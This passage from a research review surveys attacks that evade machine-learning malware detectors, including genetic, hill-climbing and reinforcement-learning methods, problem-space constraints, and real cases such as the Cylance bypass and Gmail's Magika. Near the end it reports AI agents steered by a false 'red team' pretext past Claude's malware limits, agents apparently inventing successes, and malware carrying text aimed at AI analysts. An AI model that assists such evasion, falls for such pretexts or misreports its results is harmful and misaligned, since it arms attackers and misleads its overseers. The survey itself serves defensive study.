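where *C* is the number of bytes added and λ sets the penalty for each byte, and it stops after a fixed number of queries. Each candidate specifies what fraction to take from each of a set of harmless sections. The search keeps the candidates with the lowest totals, combines pairs of them and makes occasional random changes.

### When the detector gives only a verdict

GAMMA can also work without scores. It rejects every candidate that the detector flags and relies on adding enough harmless content to produce one that passes. It then reduces the amount added while checking that the file still passes.

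Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, found a way to measure progress from yes-or-no answers. Their method, EvadeHC, applies random edits to a PDF one after another and finds the number of edits *r* after which the detector first accepts the file, and the number *m* after which the file first stops being harmful. If *r* = 3 and *m* = 5, the versions after the third and fourth edits are both harmful and accepted, so the attack has succeeded. If *r* = 6 and *m* = 4, it has failed, but the gap *r* − *m* = 2 measures how near it came. The attacker can then use hill climbing, repeatedly keeping whichever version improves this measure. The method assumes that further random edits will not make a harmless file harmful again, or make the detector reject a file it has begun to accept.

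EvadeHC evaded both PDFrate and Hidost with all 500 PDFs that the genetic search had used, with as little as one eightieth of the work of trying edits at random. It also did better than the genetic search, which used the detectors' scores. Dang and colleagues attribute this partly to how EvadeHC used the sandbox. The genetic search discarded a variant once it stopped being harmful, while EvadeHC took account of how many edits the file had gone through before that happened. Against a stricter setting of Hidost that flags more files, and with a limit of 2,500 queries to the detector, EvadeHC succeeded with 62% of the files, compared with 8% for random edits. Hiding the scores therefore offers little protection by itself, but strict thresholds and query limits make the attack harder.

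### Learning which edits work

The searches described so far start afresh with each file, except that the genetic search reused edit sequences. Reinforcement learning instead trains a program, called an agent, to choose edits from experience. The agent receives a description of the current file, makes an edit and gets a reward if the detector accepts the result. Over many files it learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next edit, which it can apply to new malware.

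In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to edit Windows programs so that they would evade a malware detector. The detector was a set of decision trees trained on 100,000 files, with a false positive rate of about 1%. The agent received 2,350 features of each file and chose among edits such as renaming a section, adding an unused import or packing the file. It earned 10 points for evading the detector and nothing otherwise. The team allowed it 50,000 edits in training and up to ten on each test file. They tested it on 200 new files from each of four groups.

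The trained agent evaded the detector with 24% of a mixed collection of malware, 19% of the adware, 12% of the ransomware and 10% of the Virut virus family. An attacker choosing the same kinds of edit at random succeeded with 23%, 18%, 9% and 9% of the same groups. Each group had at most 200 files, so a difference of one percentage point is about two files, and the experiment gives little evidence that the agent had learned anything useful. In three of the four groups, the most common successful edit was packing. An attacker choosing at random also found packing, but usually after more edits.

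Even these modest rates may overstate what a real attacker could achieve. The team ran ten of the evasive files, and only eight worked. The agent also saw features closely matching the detector's own, which Anderson and colleagues expected to inflate the results.

Reported rates were much higher for later agents. *MERLIN* (2022) evaded the EMBER model with 67% of files using one learning algorithm and 74.2% using another, and evaded MalConv with 100%. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* cites reported rates of 74% to 97% for MAB-Malware against such openly available detectors. After each success, MAB-Malware removes every unnecessary edit. This shows which changes mattered and lowers the risk of breaking the program. The genetic search on PDFs could have benefited from such a step, since its longest sequence of edits against Hidost had 85 operations but altered only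 23 features.

### Information and queries

The methods place very different demands on the attacker:

| Method | What the attacker needs | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The features, the model and its weights | None |
| Transfer from a substitute | Similar data and a good idea of the features | None, or one for each training file the target labels (100 for Biggio and colleagues) |
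| Genetic search | A score for each variant | Up to 960 per attempt (Xu and colleagues) |
| Hill climbing | A verdict for each query, and a test of whether the file is still harmful | Up to 2,500 in the limited test (Dang and colleagues) |
| Reinforcement learning on the target | A verdict after each edit | Up to 50,000 in training, then up to 10 per file (Anderson and colleagues) |
| Reinforcement learning on a substitute | A substitute for training, then verdicts from the target | Up to 20 per file (McFadden and colleagues) |

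Papers don't always label attacks according to these distinctions. Anderson and colleagues, for example, call an attack "white-box" if the attacker sees only the detector's scores, while most researchers would call it black-box.

The success rates of different studies are also hard to compare, because a new attack often comes with both a new set of edits and a new way of choosing them. McFadden and colleagues separated the two by giving every attack the same code fragments from harmless Android apps and at most 20 verdicts from the target for each piece of malware. They used seven types of detector and three sets of features, in 1,764 pairings of substitute and target. Their own agent, REPLICANT, trains on the substitute and, after each edit, either makes another or submits the app. It loses a point for every edit and every failed submission, so it learns to make few of either. The older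 attacks APG, AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid had to take their scores from the substitute in this test.

| Attack | Success, same classifier type and features | Success, all pairings | Average queries, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| APG | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random choice | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

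Random choice did about as well as two of the three older attacks. Once an attacker has a good supply of harmless code to add, much of the success comes from that code, and a search guided by the wrong model's scores adds little. Similarly, the 2018 experiment on Windows files showed only a small gap between the agent and random edits.

How much a cleverer search helps also depends on the detector. APG is greedy, always picking the fragment that lowers the substitute's score most. Against a linear SVM of the same type as APG's substitute, APG and REPLICANT both succeeded 99.1% of the time, as expected from the linear example. Against a detector trained by reinforcement learning, APG succeeded 25.2% of the time and REPLICANT 90.2%.

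REPLICANT has an advantage over transferred samples because the agent can add something else and try again when an app is detected, while an app prepared in advance either passes or fails. On average, the agent overtook the prepared apps within three queries. The test favoured attackers in that the team calculated each fragment's effect on the features and did not build and run every altered app. However, it included only malware that every detector had caught before the attack, which made evasion harder.

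## How is the altered program kept working?

Evading a detector doesn't help an attacker if the altered program no longer works. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, name three things that an altered Windows program must keep: a valid file format, the ability to run, and its malicious behaviour. A file can have a valid format but fail to run, or it can run but no longer do anything malicious. An experiment that only alters a list of the program's features, without building the altered program, tests none of these requirements.

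### From features back to a file

Computing the features φ(*z*) of a file is easy, but working backwards from a chosen list of features to a file that has them is usually impossible. Researchers call this the inverse-mapping problem. Many files can share one list of features, and some lists match no working program. In EMBER, for example, adding text to a program changes its size, byte counts and text statistics, so an attacker can't set each separately. EMBER also hashes the names of imported functions into shared slots, so an attacker can't tell from the number in a slot which function to import.

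Attacks on images mostly avoid this problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attacker can trace an image classifier's gradient back to individual pixels and change them. Most program features have no such gradient, so the attacker has to try real edits and see which ones move the features in a useful direction.

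Networks that read raw bytes fall somewhere in between. MalConv first converts each byte value into a point in an eight-dimensional space. The gradient shows which way to move the point, but the new point may not correspond to any byte. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this in two dimensions. Suppose byte 0 is at (1, 2) and byte 1 is at (1, 5), and the gradient moves a byte from (1, 2) to (1, 4.5). No byte is there, so the attacker has to use the nearest one, byte 1, which the detector may score differently from (1, 4.5).

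These differences add up over thousands of bytes. Some attacks change the points and convert them back to bytes only once, at the end, so the resulting file can fail to evade the detector even when the points did. Demetrio and colleagues partly blame this for the poor results of one such method, FGSM, in their tests. Their own attacks convert back to bytes after every step, so each new step starts from a real file.

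### Four constraints on a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues define evasion as a search over edits to the file itself. If *T* is a sequence of edits and *T*(*z*) is the file it produces, the attacker wants to

> minimise *s*(φ(*T*(*z*)))

while meeting four constraints:

- Available transformations: the attacker can use only edits that software can make automatically, which may include adding code but not removing it.
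- Preserved semantics: the altered file has to behave like the original in a chosen set of tests.
- Plausibility: a person who inspects the file has to find it believable as a genuine program.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the edits have to survive any cleaning that the defender does before classification, such as deleting code that can never run.

Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so the requirement that the altered program keep its original behavior is only as strong as the tests used to check it. Checking that a program starts is a much weaker test than checking that it still steals passwords. Whether the altered file looks plausible matters mainly when a person is likely to look at it, and is hard to check automatically.

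Many attacks fail the fourth constraint. For example, Grosse and colleagues evaded an Android detector by adding lines to the app's manifest, but a defender can find and ignore permissions that the code never uses. The font-count trick that got malicious PDFs past PDFrate has the same weakness, since a defender who notices it can stop using that feature.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove two results about when a real attack exists. If no permitted change to the features gets past the detector, no permitted edit to the file will either. If such a change exists, an attacker who knows how to set every feature to any permitted value without altering the others can always find a matching edit. This condition roughly holds for pixels but rarely for program features, so finding a feature change that evades the detector does not prove that a working evasive program exists.

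An attack that fails in feature space is more informative than one that succeeds, but only if the experiment allows every change that a real edit could make. A detector that withstands attacks limited to a few features may still be easy to evade with real edits.

### Side-effect features

Real edits usually change more than the attacker intended. To add one function call to an Android app, an attacker may also have to add the code that prepares its inputs, the classes it refers to and sometimes a permission. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes side-effect features and write them as η. If the attacker planned to change the features *x* by δ, the altered file has

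> φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η

In the previous section's linear detector example, four additions lowered a malicious file's score from 2.3 to −0.1, just below the threshold of 0. If each addition also needed supporting code whose features raised the score by 0.1, the final score would be 0.3 and the detector would still flag the file.

Side effects can also help the attacker, because code from a harmless app often brings other harmless-looking features with it. But they are hard to predict, and the same piece of code can have different side effects in different programs. An attacker can allow for this by aiming for a score well below the detection threshold, or by measuring the side effects before choosing what to add.

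### Which edits affect which detectors

The format of Windows programs leaves plenty of room for changes. It includes a header kept for compatibility with MS-DOS, gaps between sections, and space at the end of the file that Windows doesn't load into memory. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) collects the known edits that take advantage of this flexibility. Android apps and runtime behaviour need different edits:

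| Class of edit | Detectors it can affect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filling or adding bytes that Windows ignores | Networks that read raw bytes | The detector may not read that part of the file |
| Moving parts of a Windows file to make room for new bytes | Raw-byte networks, especially those that expect content in a fixed place | Windows can't load the program if the recorded positions are wrong |
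| Adding sections or imports typical of harmless programs | Static models with hand-designed features, and some raw-byte networks | The edit changes other features, such as file size |
| Replacing instructions with equivalent ones | Static models that use the code, and behavioural models if the program's calls change | A faulty replacement breaks the program |
| Adding code from harmless apps to Android malware | Static models such as Drebin | Supporting code brings side effects |
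| Adding calls that run but do nothing useful | Behavioural models | The program may act differently the next time it runs |

### Moving harmless code into Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Drebin that measures side effects in advance. They assumed a white-box attacker and started from the 500 features that counted most strongly towards a harmless verdict. For each feature, they looked for harmless apps that had it and extracted the code responsible, together with everything that code needed to work. They then put each fragment into a nearly empty app to see which features it added, and discarded any fragment that raised the malware score overall. McFadden and colleagues later used the same kind of fragment in their attacks.

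The attack disguises malware by adding code fragments, starting with the most helpful, until the detector's score is low enough. Early trials added suspiciously many permissions, so the team allowed each fragment at most one new permission and none that Android classes as dangerous. Each fragment sits behind an opaque predicate that is always false, so it never runs. The team also checked that a standard code-analysis tool did not recognise the fragments as dead code and remove them.

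The data came from about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, 17,625 of them malicious. The team trained the detectors on two thirds of the apps and ran the attack on the malware that the detectors caught in the rest. This was 5,330 apps for Drebin and 4,108 for Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly over the features. In one version of the attack, the altered app only had to score below the detection threshold, and in the other it had to score about as low as a typical harmless app.

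Every altered app that the tools managed to build evaded its detector. The tools failed on many apps, though, and the paper's 100% success rate leaves these out:

| Detector | Apps built when aiming just past the threshold | Apps built when aiming for a typical harmless score |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 89.5% | 85% |
| Sec-SVM | 80.4% | 73.3% |

These percentages are a better guide to what an attacker could have achieved with the same tools. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in the research program FlowDroid, so better software might avoid them. The detectors caused little of the loss, because the search had already accounted for side effects. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps.

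Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the altered apps on an Android emulator, which they describe as a smoke test. This can reveal a badly broken app but does not check that the malware still does its damage. The stronger evidence that it does is that their attack removes nothing from the app and the code it adds never runs. They report that an earlier attack by Yang and colleagues, which also moved code between apps, broke most of the apps it altered. That attack typically failed after ten or more changes, while evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 on average.

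### Comparing edits to Windows files

Demetrio and colleagues approach the inverse-mapping problem differently. They first choose a type of edit that should always leave the program working, such as filling an unused area, and then search only for the best bytes to write. They don't need a separate term for side effects because the detector scores the complete altered file.

The team tested this on 104 malicious programs collected in late 2018, 46 of them packed. The targets were MalConv, EMBER's decision trees, and two versions of another raw-byte network that records where in the file each pattern occurs. The team trained both versions twice, once on EMBER and once on 16.3 million files from a private collection. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detectors trained on EMBER caught 92% to 96% of the malware in EMBER's test set. The networks trained on the private collection caught only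 about half of that malware.

The success of an edit depended heavily on how the target read the file. With full knowledge of the networks, the team found that:

- Changing 58 bytes of the old MS-DOS header worked only against MalConv, while changing all the available bytes there, between 118 and 290, also lowered detection by the other networks substantially.
- Enlarging that header and filling the new space worked against every network.
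- Inserting bytes before the program's first section worked well against the networks that track position but poorly against MalConv, whose gradient in that area was mostly zero.
- Adding up to 10 KB at the end of the file worked against MalConv, which reads the first megabyte, but did little against the other networks, which read only the first 100 KB.

The team's new edits changed only about 2% of the input on average. They probably worked partly by moving content, such as section names, away from where it usually appeared in the networks' training data.

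The attacks were weaker when the attacker could only query the detector. The insertion before the first section still worked against MalConv with a genetic search, which needs no gradient, and 3,000 queries per file.

None of the attacks prepared against the networks transferred to EMBER's decision trees. The edits changed only a small part of each file, and the trees use many features besides bytes. GAMMA, which adds content from harmless programs, was the only query attack that worked against them. In its original tests, adding this content as new sections cut the trees' detection rate to below 20%.

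Demetrio and colleagues used a Windows 10 virtual machine to develop the edits and check that they did not change how programs behaved, but they did not run all the altered malware. Their results therefore depend on the assumption that edits that worked in development also worked on the other files. That is reasonable for edits to bytes that Windows ignores, but a program that checks its own file for tampering could still stop working. Some of the evasive files that Anderson and colleagues built with a wider range of edits did fail.

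The new edits are also easy to undo. A defender can ignore the unused parts of the old header, or look for an unexpected gap before the first section. Demetrio and colleagues accept this, but do not require attacks to survive preprocessing, because a defender has to know about an edit before removing it. Their argument applies to an edit nobody has seen before. Once the edit is public, Pierazzi and colleagues' stricter standard better indicates how long the attack will remain useful.

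### Adding imports

A program's list of imports is an attractive target because a program can import a function without ever calling it. In the import study by Dautartas and colleagues, the attacker knew which features the detector used and had similar training data, but did not know the detector's internal settings. The detector combined four classifiers and sorted programs into malware and five kinds of harmless software. For each malicious program, the attack picked the kind of harmless software it already resembled most, and a neural network chose which imports to add. The researchers compared this with adding the most common imports of the same kind of software, and with adding imports at random:

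| Imports added | Malware detected, imports chosen by the network | Malware detected, most common imports | Malware detected, random imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

The figures are averages over 20 repetitions, and the results varied considerably. With 20 imports chosen by the network, the standard deviation was 18 percentage points. Of the malware that escaped detection in that test, 99% was classified in the intended category.

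All of these results come from lists of features, but Dautartas and colleagues also built ten real files with 50 added imports each. To do this, they rebuilt each file's import table and added two sections. Their own detector uses only imports, so the added sections would not affect its output, but they would change the features used by a detector like EMBER. On VirusTotal, the average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71.

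The researchers designed the rebuilt files so that every original call still reached the right function, but they report no test of whether the malware behaved as before. They also did not submit files rebuilt in the same way but without the chosen imports. Rebuilding a file can break the signatures that some engines rely on, so it is unclear how much of the drop in detection was due to the imports.

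### Changing what a program does when it runs

An attacker trying to mislead a detector that scores behaviour has to add actions that really happen without disturbing the rest of the program. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) attacked two neural networks this way. The networks read the sequence of calls a program makes to Windows functions. The researchers' tool, also named Tarallo, uses the gradient to choose where to add a call and which function to call. It then edits the program to make that call and restore the program's previous state before continuing.

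Malware often behaves differently from one run to the next because of timing, network conditions or deliberate randomness, so an extra call that disguises one recorded sequence may not disguise the next. The team therefore recorded five runs of each program before altering it. They tried disguising only the longest sequence, which held the most information, and also looked for additions that disguised all the sequences at once.

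In feature space, Tarallo's white-box test used 2,708 malicious programs that the target, a detector by Li and colleagues, had caught. With a 20% limit on added calls, 97.4% of Tarallo's altered sequences evaded the detector, compared with 64.9% for an earlier method by Rosenberg and colleagues and 26.7% for random additions. Tarallo needed 27 extra calls on average, and the earlier method needed 202.

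The team then altered real programs and ran each of them five more times in a sandbox. Success depended on how many calls they could add and how many different functions they could choose from:

| Limit on added calls | Functions available | Runs that evaded, longest sequence | Runs that evaded, all sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2–3% of those the sandbox records | 98.6% (72 of 73) | 88.9% (80 of 90) |
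| 5% | Any number | 59.9% (249 of 416) | 87.0% (629 of 723) |
| 20% | Any number | 56.9% (455 of 800) | 74.7% (837 of 1,120) |
| 120% | Any number | 57.0% (806 of 1,414) | 64.8% (1,018 of 1,571) |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 99%" for real programs comes from the 73 runs in the first row. With a 20% limit and any number of functions, success was 23 to 41 percentage points lower than in feature space. This measures the loss only roughly, because the two experiments covered different selections of malware and the second counted runs instead of programs. Using all the sequences worked better in every setting except the narrowest ones, which supports the team's view that varying behaviour caused much of the difficulty.

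Digregorio and colleagues did more than the other teams to check behaviour. They listed the calls that appeared in every run of the original program, then checked that each one appeared in at least one run of the altered program. This was true in 89% of cases. They regard the figure as a lower bound, since a call may be missing only because the program happened to behave differently. But the test could also overstate how much behaviour was preserved. It combines calls from several runs and ignores their order, so a program could pass without completing its attack in any single run.

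Preprocessing may also remove the extra calls. In discussing Rosenberg's method, Pierazzi and colleagues had already pointed out that a defender could filter out calls that do no real work. Digregorio and colleagues leave methods for this filtering to future research.

For the black-box test, the team altered programs to evade Li's detector, then tried them on another by Zhang and colleagues, which also examines the arguments of each call. Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded it, depending on the method and the threshold. To get these figures, the team had to accept false positive rates of 10% to 32.5%, which are far too high for practical use. At the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues recommended, the detector could not reliably recognise even the original malware, so an attacker often would not have needed to alter it.

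## Do evasion attacks work outside the laboratory?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far on detectors they had trained or rebuilt themselves. How much these attacks matter in practice depends on whether they beat commercial products, whether criminals use them, and whether getting a file past a classifier is enough for an intrusion to succeed. Tests by researchers and vendors provide good evidence on the first point, but there is much less evidence on what criminals do.

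### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed it could get most malware past Cylance's antivirus product, PROTECT, by appending text from a computer game to each file. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) describes how Skylight's founders bought a copy of the product and reverse-engineered it to see which features it used. They found that Cylance had whitelisted some legitimate programs, including the game, and suspected that the model was biased towards anything resembling them.

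PROTECT scored files from −1,000, the most malicious, to 1,000. With the added text, the score of the WannaCry ransomware rose from −1,000 to 545, and that of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, from −799 to 998. About 84% of another 384 malicious files also evaded detection. Skylight's own summary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, gives a figure close to 90%. Cylance reported 50% in its internal tests. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a vulnerability note from the CERT Coordination Center, concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

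Skylight published its findings on 18 July without first warning Cylance, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). SC Media reported that Cylance disputed the description "universal bypass", but the company had a patch out by 21 July. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop this particular trick but thought the remaining features almost certainly made others possible.

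Skylight's method resembled the old spammers' trick of padding a message with innocent words, and it didn't need gradients or a genetic search. It worked because of a measure that Cylance had probably taken to reduce false positives. Skylight tested no other vendor's product, so the result is little evidence about products that rely less on one model.

### Vendors attacking their own detectors

In *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021), the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky tried a gradient attack on a neural network similar to the one in its products. The team trained the network on about 300 million Windows files, half of them malicious. They set the detection threshold to give a false positive rate of one in 100,000, far stricter than in most academic tests, and the network then caught about 60% of the malware in the test collection.

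The attack could add sections and text but not remove anything, and about 89% of the malicious files evaded the network. Changing only the text features was enough for 80% of them, and changing only the section statistics was enough for 73%. The team also looked for a single section that would disguise any file. The best candidate worked on 17% of files, and choosing among several sections raised this to only 25–30%. An attacker would therefore have had to tailor the changes to each file, unlike with Cylance.

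Kaspersky then assumed a more realistic attacker, who knows how the product calculates features but can't see the model because it runs on the vendor's servers. This attacker trained substitute models on different files, using the product's verdicts as labels. Attacks on the substitutes worked about as well against the original network as the white-box attack, and sometimes better, though they took more steps. They transferred much better than the attacks McFadden and colleagues tested between Android detectors, probably because the substitutes used the same features as the target. Kaspersky adjusted lists of features in both tests, with some simplifications, so the success rates for working files could be lower.

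Stronger evidence comes from Gmail, which first checks each attachment for known signatures. To save time, it then identifies the file type and sends the file only to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the tools it uses to identify file types is a neural network called Magika. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika instead of the scanners. They adapted an existing gradient-guided method for attacking language models, and found that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases. When this happens, Gmail sends the file to the wrong scanner.

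Google had released Magika as open source, and Gmail used the same weights, so anyone could have run the attack with full knowledge of the model. The team worked with Gmail staff and confirmed that some altered malware passed the entire system. The 90% figure is for Magika alone, and the test of the whole system was only a proof of concept. Still, this was an academic gradient attack on a security system in daily use, and Google deployed a hardened version of Magika in response.

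### Evasion competitions

Public competitions let people attack detectors they did not build. *Against All Odds* (2020), a paper by the winners of the defence challenge in Microsoft's 2020 competition, cites an entrant who got malware past the models by digitally signing it. This points to the same weakness that Mohammed and Zhang later found in their own classifiers, which treated a missing signature as a sign of malware.

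In 2021 the organisers gave attackers 50 malicious files and six detectors to evade. Attackers could see only the detectors' verdicts, and a sandbox checked that each altered file still behaved like the original. Kaspersky's *How we took part in MLSEC and (almost) won* (2021) reports that the company's team began with the gradient attack it had just published. The altered files fooled several models the team had trained itself, but five of the six competition models still caught them. The sixth was a poor detector that almost any change would fool. The team suspected that some models ignored added sections, a basic defence that the organisers had suggested.

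The team then switched to making each file's header and structure look like those of a harmless Windows program. One trick exploited the hashing in EMBER's features, which lets a new section with a suitable name cancel out the contribution of an existing one. The new files would have earned second place on the detectors' verdicts alone, but many failed the behaviour check, and the team finished sixth.

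The defenders' results were not realistic either. When Kaspersky's team submitted ordinary programs such as Notepad and 7-Zip, the models often flagged them as malware, and the model that won the defence track flagged most of the harmless files the team tried. Such a model is hard to evade mainly because it flags so many files, and no company could use it. The hidden test files probably resembled the EMBER training data too closely to reveal these false alarms.

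### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals rarely need the methods researchers study, because simpler ones work. Two of the team, Hyrum Anderson and Fabio Pierazzi, had published attacks themselves. The team searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

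They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, and experts had to review them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the team found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

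This sample of uncertain pages is less informative than it looks, because it would leave out pages disguised well enough for the detector to accept them confidently. Under Biggio and colleagues' formula, a gradient attack can produce such disguises by pushing an input's score well below the threshold.

The economic argument is more convincing. An attacker will choose the method that works with the least effort and expense, but researchers usually count only queries, leaving out the attacker's time and skill. In the phishing track of the 2021 competition, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winner last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

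Real systems also make a query-based search harder. The first layers of Facebook's spam detection are designed to block attacks at scale, including large numbers of test queries. The system combines the results of different layers and does not respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result.

Later researchers largely agree. Nasr and colleagues know of very few cases in which real adversaries used gradients to harm a production system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new evidence. The small number of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because defenders may never notice a successful attack, and those who do find the file can't easily tell whether its author chose the extra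 bytes with a gradient or by guessing. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

### A criminal testing laboratory

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published in 2026, describes criminals systematically testing malware against security products. Sophos discovered the testing when an unfamiliar computer appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts. The attacker had set up one virtual machine with Sophos's EDR software, one with CrowdStrike's and one with neither for comparison, and was also testing against Windows Defender.

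Several AI agents did much of the routine work. One, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others. The agents read articles by security researchers, picked out evasion techniques, reproduced them in the laboratory and reported the results. The attacker called the project a "red team" exercise, meaning an authorised test of an organisation's defences. This was probably to get around Claude's restrictions on writing malware. Sophos linked the work to real ransomware attacks and data theft, and told Help Net Security that the group was still active (*Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*).

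The laboratory produced nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 techniques. The agents first reported that most techniques failed. After several rounds of changes, they reported that almost all succeeded, but the recorded test results do not necessarily support this claim. Sophos's director of threat intelligence thought the agents had probably made up some of the successes, so the real success rate is unknown. People reviewed the work at each stage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* notes that the malware itself contained no AI.

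The case fits Apruzzese and colleagues' view in one respect, since nothing in Sophos's account suggests that the attacker calculated gradients or trained a substitute model. The techniques came from public articles, and the attacker tried them on complete products. But the case weakens the argument from cost, because agents make repeated trials cheaper and an attacker who installs the product can test against it without using a service that limits queries. The attacker still risks being noticed, because security products report back to their makers, which is how Sophos found the laboratory.

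### Malware that rewrites itself

Language models could also help malware change its own code after it reaches a victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, lists five malware families with new uses of AI. It classes two as experimental and three as seen in real operations. The group's February 2026 update added HONESTCUE, which it had first seen the previous September:

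| Malware | What the language model supplies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | A disguised version of the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands that collect documents and system information | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Help in finding passwords and other secrets on the victim's computer | Used in operations |
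| FRUITSHELL | Nothing, but the malware carries text meant to mislead AI analysts | Used in operations |
| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and runs further malware | Probably a proof of concept |

Only PROMPTFLUX was designed to rewrite itself, and it was a prototype. Its author had disabled the function that would replace the old code with the new, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's computer. Another version prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the whole program every hour. If this worked, that version would be a form of metamorphic malware, but it would depend on a connection to Gemini. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX.

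HONESTCUE obtains part of its program from Gemini while running, without changing its own code. It keeps that part in memory, so scanning files on the disk does not reveal it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes the malware to one person or a small group with limited skills.

Unit 42, the research team at another security company, Palo Alto Networks, looked at how often such malware reaches the company's customers. Its report, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), covers 405 samples. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and the company's products detected and blocked them all. Most of the others were proofs of concept, files for testing defences, or ordinary malware with a name like "ChatGPT". Unit 42 says proofs of concept were the largest of these groups but does not give a number. It concludes that existing methods catch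 AI-enabled malware because AI changes how people write the code, not how the code runs.

These figures are weaker evidence about self-rewriting malware than they seem. Unit 42 counted anything connected with AI, and it describes none of the 12 samples as rewriting itself. Most were versions of FunkSec, ransomware probably written with help from a language model. The records from customers' computers also end in June 2025, before Google found HONESTCUE. And Unit 42 searched for exact copies of the 405 files by their digital fingerprints. A file's fingerprint changes when any byte does, so this search would miss malware that had rewritten itself.

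Attackers have had more practical success using language models before an attack. Larsen (2026), of Google, reported in May that suspected Russian attackers were using AI to write large amounts of decoy code for two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which helped the malware evade static detection. Adding junk code is an old technique, and AI reduces the work it takes.

### From a missed file to an intrusion

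A security product usually has several chances to stop an attack. A mail server may scan an attachment, antivirus software may examine the file when it reaches the computer, a sandbox may run a copy, and EDR software may watch what the program does. Suppose a share *p*₁ of malicious files gets past the first check, and a share *p*₂ of those also gets past the second. The share that gets past both is

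> *p*₁ × *p*₂

If 89% of altered files evade a static model and a behavioural detector misses 20% of those, about 18% evade both. The 20% is a hypothetical figure. A real one would have to be measured on files that had already evaded the static model, because multiplying the two detectors' ordinary miss rates would be wrong if the same change can fool both.

Recipe Lister, the most widespread sample in Unit 42's collection, shows that one check can catch malware that another misses. It posed as a recipe program, and its valid digital signature at first kept static detection from flagging it. Other checks detected that the signer was rare among the organisation's programs and that the file's entropy was close to the maximum. A sandbox then identified the file as malware, and the product blocked it. The file reached more than 50 organisations but never ran successfully on a protected computer.

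Extra layers of detection don't help if one component can override or redirect the others. PROTECT also had signatures and hand-written rules, but Cylance's chief scientist told Vice that the model took precedence. When Skylight ran altered malware on a computer with PROTECT active, the product did not stop it. In Gmail, an error by Magika could keep a file from reaching the scanner most likely to catch it.

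A test of a single static model can therefore make protection look weaker or stronger than it is. Kaspersky's network caught about 60% of the malware that the company's full product detected, so of 100 such files, the other components must have caught at least the 40 that the network missed. After the attack, the network would still catch about seven. If the changes affect only the network, the full product would detect between 47 and 100 of the files, depending on how many of the other 53 its remaining components also recognise. A test of the network alone doesn't measure that number. A laboratory model, however, may have an easier test set than a real product faces, or a looser threshold, and either would make its detection rate look better.

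VirusTotal results have similar problems. An engine that misses a file there might still block the program when it runs. The Zombie ZIP archives got past nearly every engine, but they could do no harm without a separate loader. Kaspersky says that an average over all engines doesn't show how well the leading products did, and that most products still use older methods alongside machine learning. For example, some of the drop in Dautartas and colleagues' test may have come from broken signatures.

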